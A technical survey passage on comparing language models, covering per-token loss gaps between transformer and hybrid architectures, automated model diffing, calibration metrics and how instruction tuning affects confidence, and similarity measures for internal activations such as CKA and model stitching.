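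Content words also tend to be rarer and harder to predict, which could explain the contrast even if their meaning played no part. Li and Merrill therefore fitted a regression to 62 million tokens, controlling for difficulty, frequency, position and repetition. The contrast between content and function words shrank from 0.0146 to 0.0035 nats but remained distinguishable from zero. Together, the factors explained about 0.2% of the variation between individual tokens. Word class is associated with a real but small average difference between the models, and it is almost useless for predicting which model will do better on a particular noun.

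Brackets allow a comparison between tokens that look alike. The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening than on closing brackets in all seven kinds of text, by 0.010 nats in HTML to 0.077 in news. The confidence interval for this difference included zero only for books. Li and Merrill think this is because an opening bracket starts something new, while a closing bracket completes a structure that attention can find in the earlier text. But the differences are not adjusted for how hard the tokens are to predict, and opening brackets are probably harder.

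The advantage almost disappeared on tokens that completed a five-token phrase from earlier in the same text, where it was 0.0025 nats, 8% of the overall average. Both models have attention layers that can look up the earlier occurrence, which leaves little for the recurrent layers to improve.

Differences between models can cancel in an average, as they did when Li and Merrill studied three 1-billion-parameter models: a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent network without attention. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had roughly the same average log-loss. But when repeated phrases were excluded, the recurrent network did better than the transformer on the types of content word where hybrids had the largest advantage. On repeated five-token phrases, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of either other model.

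Restricting the test to those non-repeated content words also doubled the gap between the two Olmo models, to 0.0646 nats. Part of this increase arose because Li and Merrill chose the word types by looking at the final versions of the same models. But the gap on these words was also larger than the overall gap at all 29 earlier stages of training they checked.

They suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the people, objects and events in a text, which matters most for content words. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the largest possible error on a type of token grows with the number of tokens of that type. The limit is 2.3 nats for a type with 10 members and 9.2 nats for one with 10,000. This leaves more room for improvement on content words, but both limits are too far above the measured gaps to explain them.

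### Controlled tests and a second pair of models

Ordinary text mixes many influences, so Li and Merrill also wrote three kinds of artificial test:

- **Pronouns.** The text introduces a man and a woman with different roles, and later mentions one of the roles. The model must prefer the matching pronoun.
- **Entities.** The text gives two people different attributes, and later asks which of them has one of the attributes.
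- **Closing structures.** The text opens a bracket or an HTML tag, and the model must later predict the token that closes it.

Filler text separated the clue from the answer by 32 to 1,024 tokens. The hybrid did better on the pronoun test and clearly better on the entity test, where the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. On the test of closing structures, the transformer had the lower log-loss at every distance. All three tests require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone can't explain the results. They fit the idea that recurrence helps with tracking entities and attention helps with matching visible symbols, although each test uses only one narrow kind of sentence.

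The three patterns in natural text also appeared in a pair of 8-billion-parameter models from NVIDIA. The hybrid's advantage was 0.0102 nats larger on content words than on function words. The advantage was also larger on opening brackets than on closing brackets in all seven kinds of text, though the confidence interval excluded zero in only four of them. The advantage fell from 0.0251 nats on tokens that had appeared before to 0.0004 on tokens that completed a repeated 16-token phrase.

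Both pairs include only one training run of each architecture, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of text but not for variation between training runs. Models that differ only in random seed also make different predictions, and a second run of each Olmo model would show how large a contrast can arise by chance. The same patterns appeared in the NVIDIA pair, which comes from another developer, so chance alone is a less likely explanation. But the two NVIDIA models differ in more than recurrence, so the closely matched Olmo pair is better evidence about architecture.

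### What the paired loss gap leaves out

The paired loss gap uses only the probability each model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the transformer's distribution is (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05) and the hybrid's is (0.05, 0.39, 0.15, 0.41). If the second token comes next, the gap is zero, although the top tokens differ and total variation is 0.36. The gap is −2.1 nats if the first token comes next and +2.1 nats if the fourth does. If those two tokens came next equally often over many such positions, these gaps would cancel.

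The Olmo models' average gap of 0.0317 nats is a difference in log-loss, and the KL divergence between the models could be much larger. Their distributions could still differ on repeated phrases, where the gap is small, though not by much if both models give the repeated token almost all the probability.

Paired loss shows which model made the better prediction, whereas a high Jensen–Shannon divergence shows only that the predictions differ. Meng and colleagues therefore needed the token-swapping experiments to find out whether the differences helped. Recording both measures at every position would require no extra model runs.

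### Finding and describing the differences automatically

Li and Merrill chose their token types in advance, which limited them to differences they had thought to look for. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, describe a way to discover the types from the data:

1. For every word in a collection of about 80 million words, calculate the probability that each model gives it, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
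2. Add these two probabilities to a list of 768 numbers from a third model that represents the word in its context. Scale them up so that the other 768 don't swamp them.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a network that learns a set of features, here 3,000, and rebuilds each list from a small number of them, here about 50.
4. For each feature, collect the words that activate it most. Keep the feature if the two models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7.
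5. Have a language model describe what the words have in common, then check the descriptions by hand.

They applied this to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two 7-billion-parameter base models have nearly the same perplexity per word, 9.86 and 9.80, and the 13-billion-parameter base models are even closer. But comparisons between families produced more features than comparisons between sizes or between base and chat versions. The Llama models were better at predicting quotation marks and sequences of tabs, and the OLMo models were better at predicting semicolons and some HTML.

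The chat version of Llama-2-7B has a higher perplexity than its base model, 13.9 against 9.9, but was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. This shows that further training improved predictions in some contexts while making them worse on average. The chat version isn't necessarily better at predicting most words, because each feature counts once, however rare its words are.

Whether *BehaviorBox* can trace differences to a cause depends on which models it compares. Differences between a base model and its chat version must come from the chat version's further training. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 differ in data, training and tokenizer, so the features that distinguish them can't be attributed to any one of these. Some of the features for tabs and other whitespace may only reflect how the two tokenizers split whitespace.

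Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether differences in prediction appear in the text the models generate. They used the features to choose eight strings that one 13-billion-parameter model should write more often than the other, and tested these predictions on 500 texts from each. Six of the eight predictions were correct at the 5% significance level. Three of those, for tabs, "https" and commas, would also pass a stricter threshold that corrects for running eight tests.

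Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, started from the positions where two models disagree most. Model diffing is the automated search for differences in behaviour between models. They took answers that one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had written to real users' requests, fed them to both that version and another, and scored each position:

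score = KL divergence / (entropy of first model + entropy of second model)

The KL divergence was estimated from the top 20 tokens. The score divides it by the sum of the two models' entropies, which favours positions where both models are confident but prefer different tokens. For the distributions (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), the KL divergence is 2.65 nats and the score is 6.7. For A and C, the KL divergence is 1.56 nats, but A is so spread out that the score is only 1.2.

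Kempf and colleagues called the highest-scoring positions fork tokens. At each one, they had each version write 20 short continuations and asked another language model to describe how the two sets differed. The method found places where the versions differed, but mostly in formatting or minor wording. When replying to a request for an anniversary message, one version marked its options as headings in all 20 continuations, while the other put them in bold. In a mathematical answer, one version put a formula between double dollar signs and the other used single ones.

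Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may be inherently poor at revealing more abstract differences. The scoring formula probably contributed, because it gives high scores where a model is nearly certain, and a model tends to be nearly certain about its own formatting conventions. A change in tone or advice could instead shift probabilities slightly at many positions where several words are plausible, and the formula gives those positions low scores. The two versions may also differ mainly in format, since methods in the same study that compared complete answers found more tables and headings in one of them.

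The test also didn't measure whether the choice at a fork token affected the quality of the rest of the answer. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, swapping tokens that looked interchangeable was enough to change whether a model solved a problem, so a fork that seems to affect only the wording could still be important.

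## Calibration: comparing confidence with outcomes

A model is calibrated if the things it predicts with probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Measuring calibration therefore requires checking a model's predictions against actual outcomes. If one model gives an answer a probability of 95% and another gives it 70%, the distance between their distributions can't show which probability is better, but a record of how often such answers are right can. To compare the calibration of two models, researchers measure each one on the same questions.

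Changing the temperature changes a model's calibration but not its most likely token. In the customer-support example, the probability of lookup_order is 86.9% at temperature 0.5, 63.7% at 1 and 45.3% at 2. If we treat these settings as three models, their top-token agreement is 100% on any text. Suppose the correct next token follows the probabilities at temperature 1. Then lookup_order is correct 63.7% of the time, so the model at temperature 0.5 is overconfident by 23 percentage points and the model at 2 is underconfident by 18. Their average log-losses are 1.17 and 1.05 nats, compared with 0.96 for the model at temperature 1.

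Temperature scaling uses the same operation to correct a model's confidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes fitting a single temperature on a validation set (questions with known answers), then dividing the model's logits by it whenever the model is used. In the example, a temperature of 2 would give the first model the same probabilities as the second. The top answers stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But a single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about arithmetic.

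### Scoring confidence

Every measure of calibration needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence: the model's token probabilities, a figure or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging. The same model can be well calibrated when confidence is taken from one of these sources and badly calibrated when it is taken from another.

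A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

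Two other scores can be computed without bins. Let c be the stated confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

log-loss = average of −ln c for right answers and −ln (1 − c) for wrong ones

Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 questions, and 70 of the answers are right. The first model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.9, and the second assigns every answer 0.7. The first model's ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20, and the second's is 0. The first model's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and the second's is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Their log-losses are 0.76 and 0.61, respectively.

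The difference matters to a program that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. It would accept all of the first model's answers, including the 30 wrong ones, and none of the second's. Neither model helps the program separate right answers from wrong ones, because each model's confidence is the same for every answer.

### Why calibrated models can still differ

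A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists both the Brier score and log-loss as strictly proper. For the Brier score, the proof is short. If an answer is right with probability 0.7 and the model states c, the expected score is

0.7 (1 − c)² + 0.3 c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21

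This is lowest at c = 0.7. The first term measures miscalibration and is 0.04 for the model with a stated confidence of 0.9. The second term, 0.21, is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated confidence is correct.

The same split works when confidence varies. Let a(c) be the share of right answers among those with confidence c. Then

Brier score = average of (c − a(c))² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

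The first part measures calibration. Forecasting research has long called the second part sharpness, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls it refinement loss. It is small when the answers a model gives at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in this way. For log-loss, the calibration part is the KL divergence from the true frequencies to the stated probabilities, and the second part is an average entropy.

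A third model could give the same answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 for the other 40, of which 16 are right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Sharpness part | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

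The last two models are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third helps a user decide which answers to check. ECE is zero for both, so it can't distinguish them. It isn't a proper score, and any model can bring it to zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

AUROC, another common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first two models and 0.79 for the third. It measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that the first model is overconfident.

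Two models can match on all these measures and still assign high confidence to different questions. For example, another model could match the third in every column and answer the same 70 questions correctly, yet assign different confidences to as many as 44 of the 100.

### Bins and small samples

Binning can hide errors that cancel. If answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, and an equal number given 0.7 are right 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.20 when the two groups have separate bins and zero when they share one. The number of bins also matters when confidences cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) prompted GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, for its confidence in its answers to MMLU exam questions. The replies were mostly figures such as 90, 95 and 100, and switching from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

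Large differences in ECE usually remain when the number of bins changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found much worse calibration in other languages than in English for every number of bins from 5 to 25. For one Llama 3 model, the non-English ECE stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 or more bins.

Small samples bias ECE upward. In a bin with few answers, measured accuracy differs from its true value by chance, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, differences in either direction count as calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE is roughly 0.1 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 10,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that the bias is larger for smaller samples and for better-calibrated models. The bias can therefore hide the difference between a well-calibrated model and an even better-calibrated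 one.

Adding bins as the sample grows can keep the bias from shrinking. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000, using a squared version of the error. With one bin for every 20 examples, the estimate was too high at every sample size because each bin stayed as noisy as before. Ten fixed bins worked well for two classifiers but inconsistently for the other two.

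When comparing two models, it helps to test both on the same questions, then resample those questions many times to see how much the difference in ECE varies. The Brier score avoids bins, but it can look good even when a model's answers are useless. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9%, and nearly its best non-English Brier score, 0.196, though its accuracy there was no better than chance. A model that was almost always wrong and stated a confidence of about 0.42 would produce similar figures, with a squared error of only about 0.18.

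### Whole distributions and first tokens

Most of these measures use only the probability of the top answer. Suppose a model always gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, but the first option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The top answer is calibrated, but the model gives its second choice three times the correct probability and gives no probability to two options that are sometimes right. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* therefore also reports a class-wise ECE, which measures the calibration of every option's probability.

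Checking a whole next-token distribution is harder, because a text shows only one token at each position, not how often each alternative would have followed. Requests for random numbers avoid this problem because the request specifies the correct distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking for single draws from distributions such as a Poisson with mean 4, with 1,000 samples per request. The samples were often far from the target distribution. Fine-tuning on other distributions cut the error by a median factor of two to four, though it sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic.

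For multiple-choice questions, researchers often measure the model's confidence by the probability of each answer letter as the first token of the reply. But the reply may not start with an answer letter. Suppose a chat model gives "Sure" 90%, A 6% and B 2%. The raw confidence in A is 6%, but it becomes 75% after the probabilities of A and B are rescaled to add up to 100%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both versions and points out that neither measures a model's confidence in its final answer when it reasons first.

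The first token can also be an option letter without being the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote with the letters that had the highest first-token probability. The two differed in over 60% of cases for some models, and mismatches remained even when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. Models with heavy training on conversation or safety were affected most, so a comparison with a base model can confuse a change in confidence with a change in how replies begin. One fix is to prefill the reply, which means the researcher writes its opening so that the next token should be the letter.

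### Calibration of an answer's meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured confidence in an answer's meaning. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped replies with the same final answer, usually with the help of another language model. Semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

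More than 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with less than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

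Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the replies. Sampling error can't explain this, because with only 50 replies the largest share tends to come out slightly too high.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good results to how base models learn. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer on those questions would reduce its log-loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its log-loss. Pretraining minimizes log-loss, so it should find such adjustments if they are easy to learn.

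The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so the model must be able to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes a page of working. A test of this used small add-on networks trained to predict Qwen2.5 base models' own answers to GSM8K problems from the questions alone. Calibration was better where these predictions were more accurate. The proof covers only the link between calibration and log-loss, and the claim that pretraining finds the easy improvements remains a plausible assumption.

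### Entropy over long texts

A model can be well calibrated on short answers and still become miscalibrated as it generates longer text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its log-loss on human text. Text tends to become incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

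In one experiment, 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Each model received 128 tokens of the text, along with any writing prompt or problem, and generated up to 1,024 more. There were 5,000 examples of each kind of text. Log-loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising, which teacher forcing can't reveal.

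Larger models were hardly better calibrated on ordinary text. Calibration error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05 for articles and stories, and about −0.3 for code. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about 11% on ordinary text and by half on code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the difference. In their simplified model, generated text goes wrong once it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token falls as training data grows, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 1/α − 1. For code, α is about 1.5, so the predicted power is −0.33. For ordinary text, α is close to 1 and the predicted power is close to zero, because new rare tokens keep turning up. The predictions fit well, but they were tested on only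 three datasets.

Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduced entropy but raised log-loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could correct entropy without raising log-loss if another model could predict how uncertain each possible continuation would become, but the procedure takes too much computation to use.

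Matching entropy is a weaker condition than calibration at each token. It compares two averages, so overconfidence in one passage can offset underconfidence in another.

### How instruction tuning changes confidence

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU. They tested the tuned models twice, first with the base model's prompt and then with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Both prompts ended with "Answer:", so the next token should normally be a letter. The averages over the six models were:

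| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, base prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper describes the changes from the first row to the second as 3.7%, 13.1% and 6.5%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, ECE tripled and the Brier score rose by 42%. These are averages, and the increase varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma. The paper says that it scored all four options, but an ECE of 0.384 at 57% accuracy is possible only if the figures cover the top answer alone.

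If so, a model that always stated its own average accuracy a would have a Brier score of a(1 − a). Three of the six tuned models did worse than that with the base prompt, so their stated probabilities were less useful than a single constant, even though the tuned models gave more right answers. All six base models did better than the constant.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in a given answer. Depending on how the question was asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Calibration was better when the answer was in the user's message, so moving it there is an easy improvement. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency.

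Free-text answers give a similar result. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. ECE rose in every pair, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. The counts behind those ratios vary between the study's experiments (97 and 63 for the same Mistral base model), so the ECE figures are more reliable.

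Part of the increase may come from the study's measure of confidence, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If a name has a probability of 0.5 and nine nearly certain words surround it, the geometric mean is 0.93, so answers in fuller sentences look more confident. The prompt also contributed. When the tuned models received the base models' prompts, near-certain errors were less common than with the chat template, but still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

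*The Alignment Paradox* also measured how well disagreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than chance. Temperature scaling can lower overconfidence, but it can't be expected to restore the separation that tuned models have almost entirely lost.

Instruction tuning usually has two stages, and studies disagree about which one harms calibration. The first, supervised fine-tuning, minimizes log-loss on example answers. The second, preference training (for example, DPO), raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to those they rejected, and doesn't reward the model for matching its probabilities to any frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model and the version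 with only supervised fine-tuning.

However, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone worsened calibration. On exam questions in 42 languages, fine-tuning raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.023 to about 0.07, and that of Gemma2-2B from 0.051 to 0.185 or 0.317, depending on the training data. In Yoruba, which the training data didn't include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The two results are compatible, because minimizing log-loss encourages calibration only on text like the training examples, and exam questions may be quite different.

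There is little evidence on how well calibrated the newest commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities used in fine-tuning. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the next token in the example and 0 for every other token. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, label smoothing lowers the next token's target to 1 − β + β/K and raises every other token's target to β/K. At β = 0.1, the next token's target is about 0.9.

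Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing. Across the nine combinations, smoothing reduced average ECE on MMLU from 0.171 to 0.044 and left average accuracy at 59.2%. The largest improvement was for Gemma2-2B, whose ECE fell from 0.353 to 0.016 on one dataset. In the multilingual study, smoothing lowered the same model's highest ECE from 0.317 to 0.044.

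Smoothing counters overconfidence by adding an error in the opposite direction. A model that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would give a token that occurs 99% of the time a probability of only about 89%. This helps when fine-tuning would otherwise make the model overconfident, but could make a calibrated model underconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng found much less benefit for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to the small models' shorter activation vectors, which limit how large the logits can grow. With a large vocabulary, these models can't easily become overconfident, so there is little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

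## Comparing the geometry of internal activations

Researchers can't subtract one model's activations from another's the way they can subtract two distributions over the same vocabulary. The activations may differ in length, since each has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. Even if two models have the same width, the fifth number in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other, because the order is arbitrary and depends on the random seed.

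What the models do have in common is the inputs. If one model's activations for two recipes are close together and its activation for a contract is far away, a researcher can check whether the same holds in the other model, whatever the individual numbers mean. The usual procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs.
2. Choose a layer in each model and record one activation per input, either at a single token position or averaged over the text. Averaging also works when the models split the text into different tokens.
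3. Put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input in the same order. The tables can have different numbers of columns.
4. Subtract each column's average and compute a similarity score.

### Five measures

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes more than 30 such scores. Most of the language model results discussed here come from five of them.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations, ρ(i), where D is the smaller of the two widths:

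CCA = (1/D) Σ ρ(i)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) became popular after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used it to compare image networks of different depths, widths and designs. In its linear form it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY has one entry for each pairing of a column of X with a column of Y. To compute the entry, we multiply the two columns' values for each input and add up the products. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix inside them.

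Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between one model's activations for every pair of inputs, makes the same list for the other model, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible:

Procrustes distance = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

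The last measure counts shared nearest neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in the second, the score is the average of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k over all inputs.

### Four texts in three models

Suppose three models read a recipe and a contract, each in English and in French, and have these activations:

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
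|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | (2, 1) | (10, 5, 20) | (1, 2) |
| English contract | (2, −1) | (−10, 5, 20) | (1, −2) |
| French recipe | (−2, 1) | (10, 5, −20) | (−1, 2) |
| French contract | (−2, −1) | (−10, 5, −20) | (−1, −2) |

Model 2 is model 1 with its axes swapped, every value multiplied by ten, and a constant added. Model 3 has the same two axes as model 1, language and topic, but separates topics more widely than languages.

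CKA for models 1 and 3 is computed from dot products of their columns. The dot product of the two language columns is 2 × 1 added four times, or 8. The two topic columns also give 8, and a language column with a topic column gives 0, so the numerator is 8² + 8² = 128. The dot products of each column with itself are 16 and 4 for model 1, and 4 and 16 for model 3. Each model therefore contributes √(16² + 4²) = √272 to the denominator, which is √272 × √272 = 272. CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

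| Measure | Differences it ignores | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any reversible linear change, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | Rotation, overall scale, shifts | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA on ranked distances | Anything that keeps the order of distances | 1 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance, tables scaled to equal size | Rotation, overall scale, shifts | 0 | 0.63 |
| Shared nearest neighbour (k = 1) | Anything that keeps the neighbours | 100% | 0% |

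In model 1, the English recipe's nearest neighbour is the English contract, and in model 3 it is the French recipe. CCA ignores this difference because both models contain the same information. Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should. One argument for ignoring every reversible linear change is that the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such changes affect training, and that CCA can't distinguish models when each activation has more numbers than there are inputs. With four texts and activations of 1,000 numbers, almost any two models would have a CCA of 1.

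Real models can resemble models 1 and 3. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, with Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer. CKA between layers with the same number averaged just 0.05. Yet linear maps from one model's activations to the other's explained about half of the variance on tokens not used to fit them. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so two models can share a lot of information and still have a very low CKA.

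The choice of measure might matter less in special cases. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if the smallest networks able to solve a hard enough task match linearly in adjacent layers, their individual units must match too.

### Stitching two models together

A more practical test is whether one model can use the other's activations. In model stitching, the first layers of model A process the text, a small trained map converts the result to model B's width and axes, and the remaining layers of B make the prediction. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes training the map so that B's output distribution matches A's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a cheaper method, which trains a linear map only to reproduce B's activations. They then measured log-loss on web text:

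| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A into B and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium does about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but Gemma-2 2B stitched into the 9B model does much worse than either model. Converting the 2B model's activations to the 9B model's space and back degrades its predictions by only 0.01 nats, so the conversion loses little, but the 9B model's later layers can't make good use of the result. The round trip works well partly because Chen and colleagues trained the two maps to undo each other.

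Kotama and colleagues stitched together models with different architectures, using a small non-linear network to join the first 5 layers of Pythia to the last 27 of RWKV. The combined model answered 62.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for RWKV alone and 65.3% for Pythia alone.

The stitched model's log-loss was 0.12 nats higher than RWKV's on instructions like those used to train the connecting network, but 1.38 nats higher on Wikipedia articles. A linear map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the Wikipedia gap to 0.65 nats, so about half of that gap came from the connecting network rather than from a mismatch between the models.

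Successful stitching also doesn't prove that two models represent the same things. Kotama and colleagues cite experiments by Smith and colleagues in which stitching worked between a network for images and one for birdsong. A flexible enough map can translate one set of categories into an unrelated one. In the *NinaXander* experiments, pairing each token's activation with that of a different, random token destroyed the match, which rules out a map that only reproduces the overall distribution of activations. The test doesn't show whether the match is based on meaning, vocabulary or position.

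### The logit lens

The logit lens avoids the need for a map between models. It takes the activation h(ℓ) at an intermediate layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the last, applying the model's own final normalization and output vectors W:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ)))

The result is a next-token distribution for that layer. If two models share a vocabulary, a researcher can compare their layers' distributions using total variation or KL divergence, as with final outputs.

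Early layers often do badly on this test. Kotama and colleagues ran the same operation on Pythia as a control, which they called early exit. Accuracy on the science questions was 26.8% after 5 layers, about 41% after 17 and 57.5% after 25, compared with about 25% for guessing. The activations after 5 layers still contained information about the question that couldn't be extracted with Pythia's output vectors. When the stitched model converted the same activations and passed them to RWKV's later layers, it reached 62.2%.

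One remedy is to train a separate linear readout, or probe, for each layer. *KLAS* (2026) used such probes to choose where to join Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B, based on the layers' next-token distributions. The resulting models had fewer parameters than ones joined by counting layers and performed slightly better, with a word-overlap score of 0.593 against 0.576 for the smaller pair. However, a trained probe can find information that the model never uses.

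### Why unrelated activations can look similar

Raw similarity scores are hard to compare across models of different sizes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that width and depth each bias the scores.

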